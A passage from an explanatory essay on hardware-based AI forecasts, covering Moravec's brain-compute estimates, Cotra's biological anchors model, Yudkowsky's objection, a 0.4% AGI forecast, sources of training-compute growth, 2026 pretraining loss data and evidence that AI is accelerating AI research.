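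This method is attractive because large errors seem to matter little, but their effect depends on how fast computing improves. In the debate, Moravec replies that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years, which is true if computing power doubles about once a year. At recent rates of price improvement, a doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years, the same hundredfold error moves the date by 11 to 17 years. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, which corresponds to 23 to 33 years at those rates.

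### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful model in 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had asked how much computing power it takes to run a mind. Cotra asked how much computation it takes to train one, and when somebody could afford it. Her model has four steps:

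1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much computation a dollar buys.
4. Project how much a company or government would spend on one training run.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year the budget covers enough computation. Cotra used a range of values for each step, so the model gives a probability for every year.

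Biology comes in at the first step. Cotra did not know which comparison was right, so she gave each one a weight:

| Anchor | Basis for the training estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
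| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 operations in total. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied about 10^25 operations per second, the combined total for all animals alive at any one time, by roughly a billion years and got about 10^41 operations.

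The three neural network anchors, which have most of the weight, use this formula:

training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

With round numbers close to Cotra's, a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second and learns from 10^15 one-second examples needs 10^31 FLOP to train. If each example instead requires a day's work before there is feedback on success, it takes about 10^5 seconds and the total rises to 10^36 FLOP.

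Cotra's median date was about 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that a model might learn to do this research mostly from short tasks.

Her assumptions about money and hardware have held up better than the one about algorithms:

| Input | Assumption in 2020 | Record so far |
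|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, every 1.7 since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | Roughly half a billion for Grok 4 |
| Computation needed for a given result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Halves every 4 to 5 months |

The last entry converts Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold fall each year. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI measures what later developers need to match an existing model, which may be easier than reaching a new level of ability.

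The difference changes the dates substantially. Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025. Together with her other two rates, this makes effective computation grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a millionfold increase takes 15 years. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, as they have recently, the same increase takes four years.

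Her anchors may still turn out to be about right. If algorithms had improved sixfold a year since 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as 5 × 10^30 FLOP would have in 2020, which is close to the 10^31 in the short-task example.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks brains and AI systems use computation too differently for comparisons between them to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. A chart of past progress shows only the available computing power, and the forecast fails if either of the other two is unknown.

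He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if everyone knew the law was true, they couldn't calculate the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

He is confident, though, that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does in a moment can take only about 100 steps in sequence, though huge numbers of neurons work in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence. It can imitate parallel work by doing the steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't imitate fast sequential work.

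Current AI systems use only a little of this advantage. A language model with 100 layers that writes 250 tokens a second would run 25,000 layers in sequence each second, which is far above 100 but far below a billion.

Yudkowsky also points out that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste most of its energy pumping ions through membranes and still have an excellent learning method.

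One of his predictions has held up so far. In 2021 he doubted that developers would reach human-level AI by training a brain-sized model with 300 trillion parameters for 10 trillion rounds. Kimi K2.6, for example, has one trillion parameters. But his objection is a better reason to be very uncertain than to ignore hardware. Cotra's anchors, which range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, already allow for great uncertainty about how much computation a mind takes, and events so far fit the lower part of that range better than the upper.

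### The 0.4% forecast

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used hardware to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive late. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy competition whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer had worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a semiconductor physicist who had joined OpenAI.

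They set a high bar. AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They split this into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
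| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but say they chose steps that are necessary for transformative AGI and allowed for the steps affecting one another. For example, they raised their estimate of the risk of war because a country that fell behind in AI might attack.

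The lowest probability, 16%, is mostly about hardware. They estimated that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years. That is reasonable, because doubling every 2.5 years gives a factor of 64. The faster pace since 2023, however, would give about 450.

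The estimate of the brain's computation matters much more. Carlsmith's estimate is 10^15 operations per second. At late-2025 chip prices, hardware that fast in FP8 cost about $5,700, or 16 cents an hour over four years of constant use, which makes the step easy. Their estimate is 10^20, which would take hardware costing about $16,000 an hour. That is 650 times too expensive, so the step becomes very hard.

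AI systems have since provided better evidence than either estimate. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 7 × 10^12 operations per second when it writes 35 tokens a second. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, and a hard problem may require running many copies at once, but even a thousand times as much computation would be less than a ten-thousandth of 10^20. For work done at a computer, 16% now looks much too low.

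That doesn't refute the whole forecast. If the first three steps were certain, the same multiplication would give 10%. If chip production were also certain to be sufficient, which is plausible if each AI needs little hardware, the result would be 23%. The remaining doubt is about robots, regulation and disasters, and chip efficiency trends can't resolve it.

### Where the growth in training came from

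Effective training computation is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the operations doubles it. Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth in the largest runs, sixfold gains from algorithms and 36% faster chips in FP16 give this breakdown:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
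|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.36 times | 9% |
| More chips, longer runs and shorter number formats | 3.7 times | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 6 times | 53% |
| All three | 30 times | 100% |

The figure for algorithms is the least certain. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, their share falls to 41% and the share of faster chips rises to 11%.

None of this growth required small machines. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days. The processors alone could draw 10 megawatts. Rubin processors with the same combined FP16 speed would still need a building and would draw about 5 megawatts with their cooling and networking, as much as 3,000 wall outlets can supply.

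Companies have therefore expanded their computing capacity mainly by adding chips. If the average chip improved by 36% in the year when the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the number of chips must have almost doubled. Efficiency still matters because it determines how many processors companies can run on the power available at a site, but they have no reason to make machines small enough to fit under a desk.

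AI developers have also run short of chips. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the pattern of earlier GPT models, would have needed at least 200,000 processors. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it would have used about half of OpenAI's processors for three months in 2025, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible.

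### The 2026 jump in pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then measure its errors on text left out of its training data. The usual measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

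In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published this measure for its models, using code from the company's own software as the test. A Chinese technology outlet gives further values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token:

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
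|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| o3, 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

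Part of the contrast comes from how little the loss fell in earlier years. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss barely changed in the two years from GPT-4 to o3, because OpenAI's progress came from other sources, mainly training models to reason before they answer.

To see how much hardware can explain, it helps to convert loss into computation. By a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by about 10% each time effective computation doubles. The rest is a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor for its code lies. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the loss of its released models fell from about 0.90 to 0.76, which would have required these increases:

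| Assumed floor | Increase in effective computation | Share of the fall from one year of faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 times | 16% |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 13% |
| 0.6 | 60 times | 10% |

These figures are rough, because the law came from other models and other text. They suggest that faster chips account for a small part of the jump. A fivefold larger training run would account for more than half of it, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation the new models used. The table also makes the jump less surprising. If the floor is near 0.5, a 17-fold gain in one year is within the normal 30-fold growth in effective computation, and the flat years before the jump are harder to explain than the jump itself.

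OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. The measurement could be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI used little test data, but thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Anthropic measures loss on a different scale, and its figures show a milder change. The loss of its released models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. It then fell by roughly 0.025 a year, to 0.237 with Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. Anthropic's best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

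Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that led the field, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, 机器之心 reports. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Anthropic expects that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. This weakens laws that use training computation to decide which models are dangerous, such as California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's figures leave out the many experiments that made the final runs so efficient, so they don't mean that a small machine could have produced Claude.

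### Loss, computation and ability

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. On Anthropic's version of an index of AI ability, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss.

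Before the jump, the best score on Epoch AI's ability index rose steadily by about 15 points a year, from 144.6 in March 2025 to 150.0 in August and 158.6 in March 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models gained about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore came with a much smaller acceleration in measured ability.

Other measures show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI examined four measures and found an acceleration in three, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. METR measures how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks that models can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this time used to double every seven months but has doubled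 about every three and a half months in recent data.

### What AI can do in late 2026, and on what hardware

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and do much of the research at the companies that build them. OpenAI gave its models open problems for over a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions a problem that had been open for 87 years before AI helped settle it.

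AI models are less reliable in messy, real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites company data showing that models inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter research tasks than benchmarks suggest. The length of tasks that models at OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. AI also still can't do most physical work.

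The leading AI systems run in data centres, on racks of NVIDIA processors and competing chips such as Google's TPUs. They did not require a desktop exaFLOP machine, a simulated brain or a new kind of transistor.

### The best case for hardware forecasting

For many years, computation was the best single predictor of what AI could do. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before and was clearly more capable. Researchers could predict a model's loss before training it. Hardware also explains why neural networks, an old idea, became so successful only in the 2010s.

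Some of the dates were also close. Since about 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, mainly because of growth in computing power and data. Moravec's and Kurzweil's later dates also fell in the 2020s or around 2030. Most people working on AI at the time would have considered such dates absurdly early, so hardware trends gave these forecasters useful information that others ignored.

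Better algorithms may also depend on hardware, because researchers need large amounts of computation to test their ideas. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to 机器之心. If so, the 53% share for algorithms understates hardware's contribution. But hardware contributes by letting companies run more experiments, which they can do on a building-sized machine as well as on a small one.

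### What it missed

The hardware forecasts were much vaguer about what the computation would do. A chart of operations per second did not indicate that models would learn mainly from human-written text, or that they would prove theorems before they could tidy a kitchen. OpenAI admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and it cannot predict which will appear next.

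Computation also became a worse predictor once companies found other ways to improve their models. GPT-5 used about three times as much training computation as GPT-4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the length of tasks the models could complete rose 45-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though the true value could be from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many users. In You's view, OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

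The most important omission may be that AI can speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours, METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

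Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because computation is growing no faster than before. The breakdown above gives a similar figure, 2.9 times. If researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computation takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that AI is now making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The researchers' own informal estimate is twelve times.

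If this acceleration keeps compounding, the simplest extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. A shortage of computation for experiments could slow the acceleration, and so could work that AI still does badly. A simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in the group's *Notes*, predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Neither forecast depends on when a computer matches the brain's speed. Hardware now matters to them mainly because it limits how many experiments AI researchers can run.
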